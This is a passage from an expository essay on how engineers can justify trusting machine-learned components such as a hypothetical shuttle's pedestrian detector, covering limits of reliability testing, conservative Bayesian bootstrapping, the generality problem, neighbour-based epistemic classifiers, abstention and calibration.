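because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A detector with no misses in 10,000 scenes thus has an upper bound of 0.03 percent. To show a rate of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours. A single shuttle would take some 342,000 years to accumulate them, and a thousand shuttles would take 342 years. If one failure occurred along the way, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

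The word "confidence" causes confusion here because it has two uses, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes as having "radically different meanings". Classical confidence describes how severe the test is. At 95 percent, a detector whose rate is at or above the bound would fail the test at least 95 percent of the time. Bayesian confidence is the probability that this detector's rate is below the bound, and calculating it requires a prior, a probability assigned before the test. Suppose developers submit 1,000 detectors, of which 990 are bad, and each bad one has a 5 percent chance of passing. About 50 bad detectors will pass, so even if all 10 good ones pass too, only about one in six of the approved detectors is good.

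Bloomfield and Rushby add that statistical testing is demanding even for a failure probability of one in a thousand. Testers must draw the trials at random from the mix of situations the system will meet in service, and they must judge every result correctly. People who label street scenes for a pedestrian detector sometimes overlook a pedestrian. If they overlook one in a thousand, the test cannot establish a miss rate far below that.

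Testing can still support modest claims. About 30,000 suitable trials without a failure would show a failure probability below one in 10,000, and running that many trials is realistic for many components. For a learned component whose errors do little harm or are easy to correct, such a record may be enough justification.

### Why testing cannot reach the lowest failure rates

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing cannot demonstrate the low failure rates expected of the most critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one in a billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives an average time to failure of about ten billion hours. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure.

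| Copies on test | Expected duration of the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A satisfactory statistical test would take even longer, because a single failure gives a very uncertain estimate of the rate.

Running the trials faster than real time helps only with slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if a trial takes a tenth of a second, a system receiving one input a day would need 1.32 years of testing, while one receiving ten inputs a second would need the full 1.14 million years. The shuttle's camera takes 30 images a second. Engineers could replay recordings on thousands of computers at once, but people would first have to record and label billions of hours of varied street scenes.

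Another approach is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from six experimental programs. For one of them, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give data from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later repairs improve the program less. A repair may also introduce a new fault. This is a particular worry for learned components because retraining can change parameters throughout the network and alter its behaviour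 in scenes it used to handle correctly.

Engineers might instead combine several programs and rely on a majority vote. Suppose three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But if joint failures actually occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal none, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Engineers therefore have to show that joint failures are rare enough, which raises the original testing problem again.

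Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a Bayesian route. They considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. With their chosen representation of ignorance, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a one-in-eleven chance of running another 10,000. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to give even odds of another billion.

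An observer with a favourable prior opinion can draw a stronger conclusion from the same test, but that conclusion depends mostly on the prior opinion. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the program has an even chance of surviving a million hours. With one typical choice of prior, the observer must already have given it a 46 percent chance of doing so before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini blame the scarcity of evidence rather than the statistical techniques. Even if engineers built a system this reliable, "we would not know of our achievement" until it had been in use for a very long time. Its outputs could be justified in Goldman's sense throughout that time, but nobody could show a regulator that they were.

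### Conservative Bayesian inference

The main reply is that testing alone is not enough, but the prior can come from another source. In conventional engineering, analysing a program's design may lead people to believe that it probably contains no faults, meaning defects that would cause a dangerous failure. A program without faults will never fail, however long it runs. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) showed how to combine this belief with a test record, using a method from a family called conservative Bayesian inference.

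Let P be the prior probability that the system has no faults. If it does have faults, let q be its probability of failing in any one hour. After n failure-free hours, the probability that it survives another m hours is

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The numerator is the probability of surviving both the test and the later period, and the denominator is the probability of surviving the test. Nobody knows q, so Strigini and Povyakalo choose the value that makes R as low as possible. They also prove that a more complicated set of beliefs about q would not give a lower result. An assessor therefore has to defend only one number, P.

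The most dangerous value of q lies between the extremes. If q is high, the test will almost certainly expose the fault. If q is extremely low, the fault will probably not cause a failure in the later period either. With P at 95 percent and a later period ten times as long as the test, the worst value of q is about 0.24/n. A faulty system then has a 78 percent chance of passing the test. Passing lowers the probability of a fault from 5 percent to 4 percent, and a faulty system that passes has a 91 percent chance of failing later. A system that passes the test therefore has about a 3.6 percent chance of failing in the later period.

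The formula gives these worst cases for other periods and for a weaker prior:

| Length of the later period | Chance of failure with P = 95% | Chance of failure with P = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, with no testing | up to 5% | up to 50% |
| 100 times the test | 4.7% | 48% |
| 10 times the test | 3.6% | 40% |
| Same as the test | 1.3% | 17% |
| One tenth of the test | 0.2% | 2.6% |

Bloomfield and Rushby state that when people are 95 percent confident that a system is free of faults, n hours without failure make another 10n such hours likely. The calculation supports them, but the chance of failure was at most 5 percent before the test, and the test lowered this ceiling by only 1.4 percentage points. If people start only 50 percent confident, the same test leaves a chance of failure of up to 40 percent. The observer in Littlewood and Strigini who starts with no opinion would put that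 chance at 91 percent.

Testing adds more when the period ahead is short, and it also rules out the worst systems. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine aircraft software that has a 90 percent chance of being free of catastrophic faults but would otherwise fail on one flight in a hundred. Nobody would accept that risk. Software that bad would have only about a 0.004 percent chance of completing 1,000 test flights without failing, so a modest test programme would rule out that failure rate.

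They also warn that a prior can look cautious and still lead to overconfidence. For example, an assessor might assume that if the system has faults, every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average. Such a system would fail almost at once, so even a short test without failures makes the assessor very confident. With P at 95 percent and 1,000 successful trials, this assumption puts the chance of failure in the next 10,000 trials at about 0.005 percent, while the worst-case figure is more than 700 times higher.

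Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case predictions of failure-free operation for further sets of prior beliefs. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the approach to a vehicle that moves to a new operating domain. In its numerical example, the assessors start with 80 percent confidence. This rises to 84 percent after 200 failure-free scenarios in the new domain, and to about 90 percent when they add 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain. It levels off there, at a limit that depends on the assessors' initial assumptions as well as the amount of old evidence.

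### Bootstrapping

A system can enter service without a billion hours of evidence because, in bootstrapping, each period of safe service provides the evidence for a longer one. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that a new system will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, because only a few copies are in use. Under the tenfold rule, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin. If the year passes without a failure, the record is 110,000 hours, which supports another 1.1 million. After five such stages, the record would exceed 1.6 billion hours.

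At a prior confidence of 95 percent, the chance of failure in each stage is at most 3.6 percent, given success in the earlier ones. The chance of a failure at any time remains below the original 5 percent. Adding the ceilings for five stages would give 18 percent, but each ceiling assumes a different worst value of q, and the system has only one true value. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version by Peter Bishop and colleagues, who tie each stage of a driverless vehicle's deployment to a worst-case prediction over a limited "confidence horizon".

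Bootstrapping exposes the first users to more risk than later ones. A 3.6 percent chance of failure in 100,000 hours averages 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 360 times the aviation figure for catastrophic failures. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethically sound as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage. They report criticism from Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist, who objects to bootstrapping from tests and accumulated experience alone but accepts it when there is justified prior confidence. His distinction is consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, in which an observer with no prior opinion would expect the system to fail during the first tenfold extension, with odds of ten to one.

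A single failure during service invalidates the argument because, as Strigini and Povyakalo note, the probability that the system has no faults drops to zero. They regard this as a strength of the method, since operators of critical products normally respond to a failure by withdrawing the product or finding and fixing the fault, and then have to build a new argument. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating in the meantime.

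### Where the prior comes from

The reply to the 1993 papers therefore depends on whether anyone can justify a figure such as 95 percent. For conventional software, the evidence comes from the requirements, design and code, which engineers can examine and sometimes prove correct. Even then, turning this evidence into a probability is difficult. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) treated the step from following a standard to confidence that the software has no faults as part of a theory, and proposed to test it experimentally.

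The developer's history is one possible source of the prior. Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's rule to the products of a development method, counting each as a success or a failure. A 95 percent prior probability that a new product has no faults would then require 18 earlier products, all fault-free and similar to the new one. But nobody can be certain that a product has no faults, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between programs. Strigini and Povyakalo propose replacing "no faults" with a failure rate close to zero, which long service can support. They admit that evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available.

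A learned component is in a much worse position. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that its behaviour results from experiment, and that nobody understands its inner workings well enough to justify prior confidence in it. The shuttle's detector has a more direct problem, because it has already missed ten people in testing. If a miss counts as a failure, P is zero and further testing cannot raise it. The engineers also cannot claim a failure rate close to zero, because a component that misses one person in a thousand will miss many people in service.

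The engineers could apply the method to the whole shuttle and count only collisions as failures. The ten misses would then not rule out a high P, but the engineers would have to explain why a shuttle whose detector sometimes misses people will not hit them. They could not explain this from the detector's test record.

### The generality problem

A test record also does not determine which error rate applies to a given output. Suppose again that all ten misses were among the 100 night scenes of people in dark clothes, and that 2,000 of the 10,000 test scenes were at night. The detector's miss rate is then 0.1 percent overall, 0.5 percent at night and 10 percent for people in dark clothes at night. One evening the detector reports "no person ahead" on an unlit street. Under reliabilism, the justification of this output depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. That process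 can be correctly described as the detector, as the detector at night, and perhaps as the detector looking at somebody in dark clothes at night, and the error rates for these descriptions differ by a factor of up to 100.

Philosophers call this the generality problem. In the 1990s, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman developed it into one of the best-known objections to reliabilism. A very broad description of the process hides the cases in which it performs badly, while a very narrow one makes the theory trivial. If the process is "this network applied to exactly this image", it gives the same answer every time, so its error rate is either 0 or 100 percent, and an output would be justified whenever it was true and only then.

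The usual definitions of reliability do not specify which cases to count. Durán follows the philosopher William Alston, for whom a reliable instrument gives good results over "an appropriate range of cases", and Vandenburgh refers to the "relevant" situations. Durán acknowledges that an algorithm may be only locally reliable. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about conventional software in 1993, noting that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment. A country or a hospital is easy to identify, but street scenes can be divided in countless ways by lighting, weather and clothing.

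The type of output matters too. Vandenburgh observes that if 2 percent of patients have a disease, a model that almost never reports it will be right about 98 percent of the time, even if its outputs are unrelated to the disease. Similarly, if one scene in 100 on a road contains a person, a detector with a covered camera that always reported "no person ahead" would be right in 99 percent of scenes.

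Engineers can measure a separate failure rate for each situation instead of a single overall rate. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a reliability model that does this for learned components in safety-relevant roles. This gives the shuttle more useful information, but somebody still has to decide how to divide up the situations, and each division leaves less evidence for each part. Even if the detector had found all 100 people in dark clothes, the upper bound on its miss rate in such scenes would have been about 3 percent. Lowering the bound to 0.03 percent for each of 100 kinds of scene would take a million scenes and no misses.

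Hans Reichenbach, who met the same difficulty in probability theory, advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. His rule is awkward for safety because less thorough testing can make an output appear better justified. If the engineers had never tested the detector at night as a separate category, the narrowest class with reliable statistics would be "all scenes", and the output on the unlit street would receive the reassuring rate of 0.1 percent.

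A cautious engineer would use the worst rate among the classes the case might belong to. The shuttle can detect that it is night, but if the detector has missed someone, the shuttle cannot determine that the person is wearing dark clothes. It would have to treat every "no person ahead" at night as if the detector missed one person in ten, and drive slowly enough to allow for that. This policy is sensible, but it protects only against weaknesses that the testers have already found.

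## The view that each output needs evidence of its own

To avoid slowing down for every night scene, the shuttle would need evidence from each image as it arrives. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) proposed a way to gather such evidence in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*. They worked at GE Research, where learned components are used in industrial control and healthcare. They argued that high average accuracy cannot justify relying on a single prediction, because even a model that is usually right can do irreparable damage with one mistake.

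Their proposal borrows from a classical theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. They treat the component's output as the belief. They drop the truth requirement, since nobody can check whether the output is true when it is used, and focus on justification, which has to come from training examples that resemble the input.

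### How an epistemic classifier works

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers, the activations. In early layers these numbers stay close to the pixels, while in later layers they mostly reflect whatever separates one class from another. To build what Virani and colleagues call an epistemic classifier, engineers choose between one and three layers of a trained network and store the activations of every training example in them. When a new input x arrives, the program takes four steps:

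1. The network makes its prediction, g(x). This is the belief.
2. In each chosen layer i, the program finds the training examples whose activations lie within a fixed distance of those of x. The labels of these neighbours form the support, Sᵢ(x).
3. If any layer has no neighbours, the justification J(x) is empty. Otherwise J(x) is the union of the supports, meaning every label that appears in at least one of them.
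4. If g(x) is the only label in J(x), the verdict is "I know". If J(x) contains g(x) and other labels too, it is "I may know". If J(x) is empty or lacks g(x), it is "I don't know".

Suppose the shuttle's detector has two classes and outputs "no person" for each of three scenes.

| Scene | Neighbours in the earlier layer | Neighbours in the later layer | Justification | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
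| Empty street at noon | 6 "no person" | 9 "no person" | {no person} | I know |
| Grey shape at dusk | 4 "no person" | 5 "no person", 2 "person" | {no person, person} | I may know |
| Overturned lorry | None | 3 "no person" | Empty | I don't know |

The two weaker verdicts call for different responses. In the dusk case, the training data conflict, so another sensor or a closer look may settle the matter. The lorry is unlike anything in the training data, so the shuttle has no basis for an answer.

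If the radius is very small, no input has neighbours and every verdict is "I don't know", while a very large radius gives every input neighbours of every class, so every verdict is "I may know". Virani and colleagues choose the radius that gives the most "I know" verdicts on a separate set of labelled examples. They also tried using the k nearest neighbours, however far away these are. This adapts better to regions with few examples, but it always finds k neighbours, even for an unfamiliar input such as an overturned lorry.

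They recommend combining a layer near the output with an earlier one because of adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to make a network err. In the last layer, a successful attack may place the image among examples of the wrong class, so that all its neighbours support the wrong answer. In an earlier layer, the altered image may still lie near examples of its true class, or near no examples at all.

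### What the experiments found

Virani and colleagues compared their method with a common, simpler one that accepts an output when the classifier's highest softmax score exceeds a threshold. The softmax is the classifier's last step and gives each class a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. The researchers set the threshold so that both methods accepted similar shares of ordinary inputs. They tested both on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on photographs of German traffic signs in eight groups, before and after an attack that changed the pixels in small steps.

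| Test images | Softmax threshold: share accepted | Accuracy on those | Fixed radius: share given "I know" | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, unaltered | 62.2% | 99.8% | 59.0% | 99.7% |
| Digits, attacked | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0.0% | – |
| Signs, unaltered | 46.6% | 100.0% | 48.8% | 99.9% |
| Signs, attacked | 63.1% | 6.4% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The new method had no advantage on unaltered images. The attack made the softmax threshold accept more digits than before, nearly all of them wrongly, while the fixed radius accepted none. The fixed radius was only partly successful on traffic signs, where it gave about 14 in every 100 attacked signs the verdict "I know" with a wrong answer, compared with 59 in 100 for the threshold. Using the k nearest neighbours instead of a fixed radius led to 22 percent of the attacked digits being accepted, at an accuracy of 2.8 percent, which suggests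 that much of the protection comes from the ability to find no neighbours.

The method also withheld many correct answers. It gave a weaker verdict to 41 percent of the unaltered digits, and the network had classified 91 percent of those correctly. It caught roughly 95 percent of the network's errors but withheld a correct answer for more than a third of all the digits. On the traffic signs, it withheld a correct answer for almost half.

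Virani and colleagues name several limits. Searching for neighbours takes a lot of computation when each layer holds many numbers, and is impractical for the large early layers of the most capable vision networks. Storage grows with the training set, and there may be no neighbours where examples are sparse. They consider the most crucial problem that mathematical distance is a poor measure of similarity in meaning, especially in layers near the input. For example, shifting a photograph of a pedestrian slightly to the left may change most of its pixels. Distances in later layers match meaning better, but an attack has already taken effect by that point.

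The method also faces a philosophical difficulty, because its 99.9 percent accuracy on unaltered signs is an average over the roughly 6,160 that received the verdict "I know", about six of which were wrong. The method therefore replaces the class "all traffic signs" with the narrower class "signs whose neighbours agree". This is still useful, because the shuttle can recognise the narrower class while driving. But to show an error rate of one in a million within that class, an engineer would need about three million such cases without an error.

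### The safety condition on knowledge

Long before machine learning, philosophers had reasons to ask for more than a high rate of correct judgments. In a well-known hypothetical case, a bus causes a crash, and the only evidence about its owner is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 percent of the buses in the city. Blaming the company would be right four times out of five, yet most people think a court should not hold it liable on that evidence. The evidence would have been the same if another company's bus had caused the crash. Vandenburgh compares this with relying on a model because it is usually right. He argues that people should act on an output without further inquiry only if they are in a position to know that it is correct.

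One proposed requirement for knowledge is the safety condition, an epistemological term unrelated to physical safety. A belief meets the condition if it could not easily have been false, or more exactly, if it is true in every nearby situation in which the person would still hold it. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock when the time happens to be 8:14 has a true belief that fails the condition, because a minute later the clock would have led them to the same belief and it would have been false.

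Suppose the shuttle's detector has learned to detect people only near pavements. On a wide, empty junction it correctly outputs "no person ahead", but it would have given the same output if someone had been crossing. If someone could easily have been there, the output fails the safety condition even though it is true.

Whether an output meets the condition also depends on the surroundings. Vandenburgh imagines a program that detects Covid from chest X-rays but mistakes SARS for it. Its diagnoses may count as knowledge in a hospital that rarely sees SARS, but where SARS is common even its correct diagnoses do not, since the patient could easily have had SARS instead. He reasons similarly that the mere possibility of an adversarial attack does not undermine an output, just as people can learn from honest speakers even though a convincing liar could deceive them. It matters whether an attack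 is likely where the system operates, and securing the data from its camera may be enough to make one unlikely.

The epistemic classifier and the safety condition both examine nearby cases, but they measure nearness differently. If a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, the situation hardly changes, but many pixels in the X-ray do. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the distance between the copy and the original is zero, although the two situations are very different. Vandenburgh concludes that the distance between images does not by itself establish how near two cases are in the philosophers' sense. Proofs that no small change to the pixels alters an output have the same limitation.

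*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related rule for language models. The system withholds an answer when small changes to the question would strongly affect the answer but the model's reported uncertainty is low. This catches fragile answers, but it would miss a wrong answer that the model gives to every version of a question.

### Abstention and the answer rate

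Engineers studied abstention, or withholding an answer, long before epistemic classifiers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for trading errors against refusals. Suppose a wrong "no person ahead" does 1,000 times as much harm as slowing down. Driving on then has the greater expected harm whenever the probability that someone is there exceeds one in 1,000, so the shuttle should slow above that threshold. The rule requires trustworthy probabilities, and obtaining them is the problem of calibration.

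Without such probabilities, engineers can still rank outputs by a score and accept those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets the component answer more often but usually also raises the error rate among its answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the main practical problem as finding the threshold that lets the component answer as often as possible while keeping errors within a set limit.

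The benefit of abstaining depends on how the detector's scores rank the scenes. If the shuttle's detector abstained on exactly the 100 test scenes of people in dark clothes at night, which contain all ten of its misses, it would answer on 99 percent of scenes and miss nobody. If it abstained on 100 scenes at random, its expected miss rate would stay at 0.1 percent. If it gave the 100 dark scenes its highest scores, it would abstain on other scenes instead, and its miss rate would rise slightly.

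Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real systems fall short of a perfect ranking. With a perfect ranking, a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time could answer 90 percent of cases without error. To answer 95 percent it would have to accept some errors, and its accuracy would be 0.90/0.95, or 94.7 percent. They attribute the shortfall to five sources:

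- ambiguous inputs, for which no rule is always right
- a model too simple for the task
- scores that rank wrong answers above right ones
- too little data for setting the threshold and measuring accuracy
- imperfect training and changed conditions

Adjusting the scores to better match the frequency of correct answers hardly helps, because most such adjustments leave the ranking almost unchanged. In tests on a standard set of small photographs, averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking most. When Rabanser and Papernot corrupted test photographs, or tested a cancer detector on images from a different hospital, the shortfall widened and abstention became worse at separating easy inputs from hard ones. Abstention is therefore less reliable in conditions where the component is likely to make more errors.

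### Abstention in language models

Language models can abstain from answering questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that comparing models is misleading when their answer rates differ. They imagine one model that answers 5 percent of questions with 99 percent accuracy, and another that answers 80 percent with 90 percent accuracy. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05 percent of all questions, and the second to 8 percent. But the second might also reach 99 percent accuracy if it answered only the 5 percent it was most confident about.

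Zhang and colleagues therefore compared methods at equal answer rates, using three openly available models and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain, made fewer errors than the untrained model did with a threshold on its confidence. But the two approaches were about equally good at choosing which questions to decline. On average, the original model would have got 84.3 percent of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, compared with 84.6 percent for the best threshold method. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models only for accuracy and then applied a threshold, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, although their method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Operators can also change the answer rate after training by moving the threshold, whereas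 TruthRL's answer rate barely changed even when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

A confidence score that works well on one task may work poorly on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a score that the model Qwen-7B produces by checking its own answers. On school science questions, at an answer rate of 80 percent, the error rate was 27.1 percent with this score, compared with 36.9 percent with a score based on average word probabilities. On questions designed around common misconceptions, the self-check lowered the error rate only from 44.4 to 39.5 percent, and another simple score did better. None of these error rates would be acceptable in a safety-critical system.

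*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) presents the recent method most similar to the epistemic classifier. It combines the model's usual score with the distance to the nearest training example and a count of how many of the nearest examples, taken in order, have the same label and were classified correctly. Schmaltz fitted it to film reviews, set a target of 95 percent accuracy, and then tested it on social media posts. An ordinary softmax threshold on the same language model accepted 96 percent of the posts and classified 78 percent of those correctly. The new method accepted fewer than 2 percent and made no errors on those, so it recognised the material as unfamiliar but left almost all of it unclassified.

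### What happens after a component abstains

When a component abstains, the case passes to a fallback, and the system is safe only if that fallback can handle it. If a program abstains from outlining a tumour, the physician has to draw the outline by hand, which takes some time. An automated shuttle has less time because it is already moving. It can slow down, stop, take another image or request help from a person, but stopping on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance creates a new hazard.

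The fallback may also fail when many components abstain at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a team of human agents, which Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that some stopped cars blocked others, so that handling each car's request separately might not clear the road. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned of hundreds of stopped cars in an earthquake, flood or fire.

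Such a backlog can form quickly. If 1,000 shuttles each send one question an hour and each answer takes a minute, about 17 people working without a break can keep up. If a power cut raises the rate to ten questions an hour per shuttle, keeping up takes about 167 people. Designers who treat abstentions as independent events will hire far too few people, because a power cut makes many shuttles abstain at once.

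Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This raised the answer rate and so reduces the load on the human agents, but it improves safety only if the cars are right in the cases they used to refer to them. Waymo's account gives no error rate for those cases.

### The regress objection

Neighbouring examples support an output only if the new input has the same true label as they do. Nobody has checked that label, so relying on the neighbours still requires the kind of inference Hume questioned, though only about a single case. Someone also has to choose the layers, the distance measure and the radius that define a neighbour. Goodman's riddle applies to all three choices, because any two images are alike in some respects and different in others.

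Suppose again that no training photograph shows a person with an open umbrella, but that many show café parasols, labelled "no person". A photograph of a pedestrian under an umbrella might lie close to the parasol photographs in both layers. The detector would report "no person", every neighbour would have the same label, and the verdict would be "I know". If the engineers justified their radius by the accuracy of past "I know" verdicts, they would again be relying on a track record.

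Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) give experimental evidence in *Leveraging Data to Say No* that the choice of distance matters. They studied systems that judge whether a caption fits an image by the distance between the caption's activations and the image's. The scores of correct labels varied much more for some classes than for others, so a single threshold can be too strict in one region and too lax in another. They improved the scores by averaging over neighbours from a reference collection and comparing each caption with rival captions. But the choices of collection and number of neighbours need support too.

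Abstention can guarantee that a learner never errs when it answers, but only if the true rule is among those it considers. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a 2010 result of this kind by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, for cases with no ambiguous inputs and a finite class of rules. Their learner answers only when all the rules that fit the examples agree. If the class consists of the rules of learners A, B and C from the earlier example, it abstains on all three unseen inputs, because the rules disagree on each. With more examples, fewer rules fit, and the share of inputs it answers approaches 100 percent. If the true rule is not in the class, the rules that fit can all give the same wrong answer.

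The best reply is that evidence about a single output, though it cannot end the regress, replaces a broad assumption with a narrower one that engineers can test. Relying on average accuracy means assuming that the present scene is like the test scenes as a whole, while relying on neighbours means assuming that scenes within a certain distance share a label. Engineers can check the second assumption on held-out images, separately for night and day or for each type of road, and reject a distance that fails. Such a check can also lead to the rejection of every output, as happened when Schmaltz applied his method to a set of true and false statements and found no group of one model's outputs that met the 95 percent target.

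This reply convincingly defends using such evidence alongside a test record, since the attacked digits show that neighbours can reveal errors that a confidence score does not. It does not justify replacing the record with that evidence, because engineers need the record to choose the radius and to learn how often "I know" is wrong. The reply also does not resolve the umbrella case if the held-out images have the same gap as the training images. In that case, the engineers would discover the error only if someone thought to photograph people in the rain.

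## The view that each output should carry a calibrated uncertainty

A verdict of "I know" means that the evidence for an output is good, but it doesn't show how often such outputs are wrong. Advocates of calibrated uncertainty want each output to come with that figure, as a weather forecast gives the chance of rain. They hold that people can safely use a component that is sometimes wrong if they know how far to trust each output. The National Academies observe that traditional safety engineering tries to remove uncertainty, and argue that a system with imperfect sensors should hedge against it. If a vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the vehicle should slow down and move closer, and at night it could turn up its headlights. It should keep well away from an unfamiliar object that looks able to move. The vehicle can do this only if its components report how uncertain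 their outputs are.

### How probabilities and costs set a threshold

Suppose the hypothetical shuttle's detector reports a probability p that a person is ahead, and the shuttle can drive on, slow down gently or brake hard. The engineers assign a cost of 10,000 to hitting a person, 1 to a hard stop, which may throw a standing passenger off balance, and 0.1 to slowing gently. If a person is ahead, they assume that driving on causes a collision, that slowing gently prevents 99 percent of these collisions, and that a hard stop prevents them all. The expected costs are:

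- driving on: 10,000p
- slowing gently: 0.1 + 100p
- braking hard: 1

Driving on and slowing have the same expected loss when 9,900p = 0.1, or when p is about one in 100,000. Slowing and braking have the same expected loss when 100p = 0.9, or when p is 0.9 percent. The shuttle should therefore drive on below the first value, brake hard above the second, and slow gently in between. At a probability of one in 1,000, slowing has an expected loss of 0.2, compared with 1 for a hard stop and 10 for driving on.

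A wrong probability can lead to the wrong action. If the true probability is one in 1,000 but the detector reports one in a million, the shuttle drives on, and the expected loss is 50 times that of the best action. If the detector reports 2 percent instead, the shuttle brakes hard, and the expected loss is only five times that of the best action, so overconfidence that the road is clear is the worse mistake here. The thresholds also depend on the losses assigned to each outcome, which somebody has to choose. Making the loss from a collision ten times as large would lower the first threshold to about one in a million.

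### Calibration and its measures

A component is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Here Ŷ is the class the network reports, Y is the true class and P̂ is the stated confidence. No finite test can check this for every value of p, so testers sort the outputs into bins of similar confidence. For each bin B they calculate the share of correct outputs, acc(B), and the average confidence, conf(B). The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

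ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose one bin holds 1,000 outputs, all with a confidence of 90 percent, and 820 of them are correct. The gap between accuracy and confidence is |0.82 − 0.90| = 0.08. If the test has 10,000 outputs and the gap in every other bin is 0.01, the expected calibration error is 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.017. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.08.

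The gap can be zero because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 outputs were correct, but that the detector was right in 776 of 800 daytime scenes and only 124 of 200 night scenes. The bin would show perfect calibration at a stated 90 percent, although the detector was right in 97 percent of daytime scenes and 62 percent of night scenes. The generality problem arises here too, because the measured accuracy depends on how the scenes are grouped.

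A calibrated forecast can also be useless. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is trivially calibrated. Similarly, if one street scene in 100 contains a person, a detector that reports a 1 percent chance of a person in every scene has an expected calibration error of zero. With the costs above, the shuttle would brake hard in every scene. A useful detector must also distinguish scenes with people from scenes without them.

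### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues found that the larger networks of the following decade made fewer errors but were not well calibrated. Guo and colleagues also tested a simple correction for the miscalibration.

| Images | Network | Calibration error before correction | After temperature scaling |
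|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 100 classes | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
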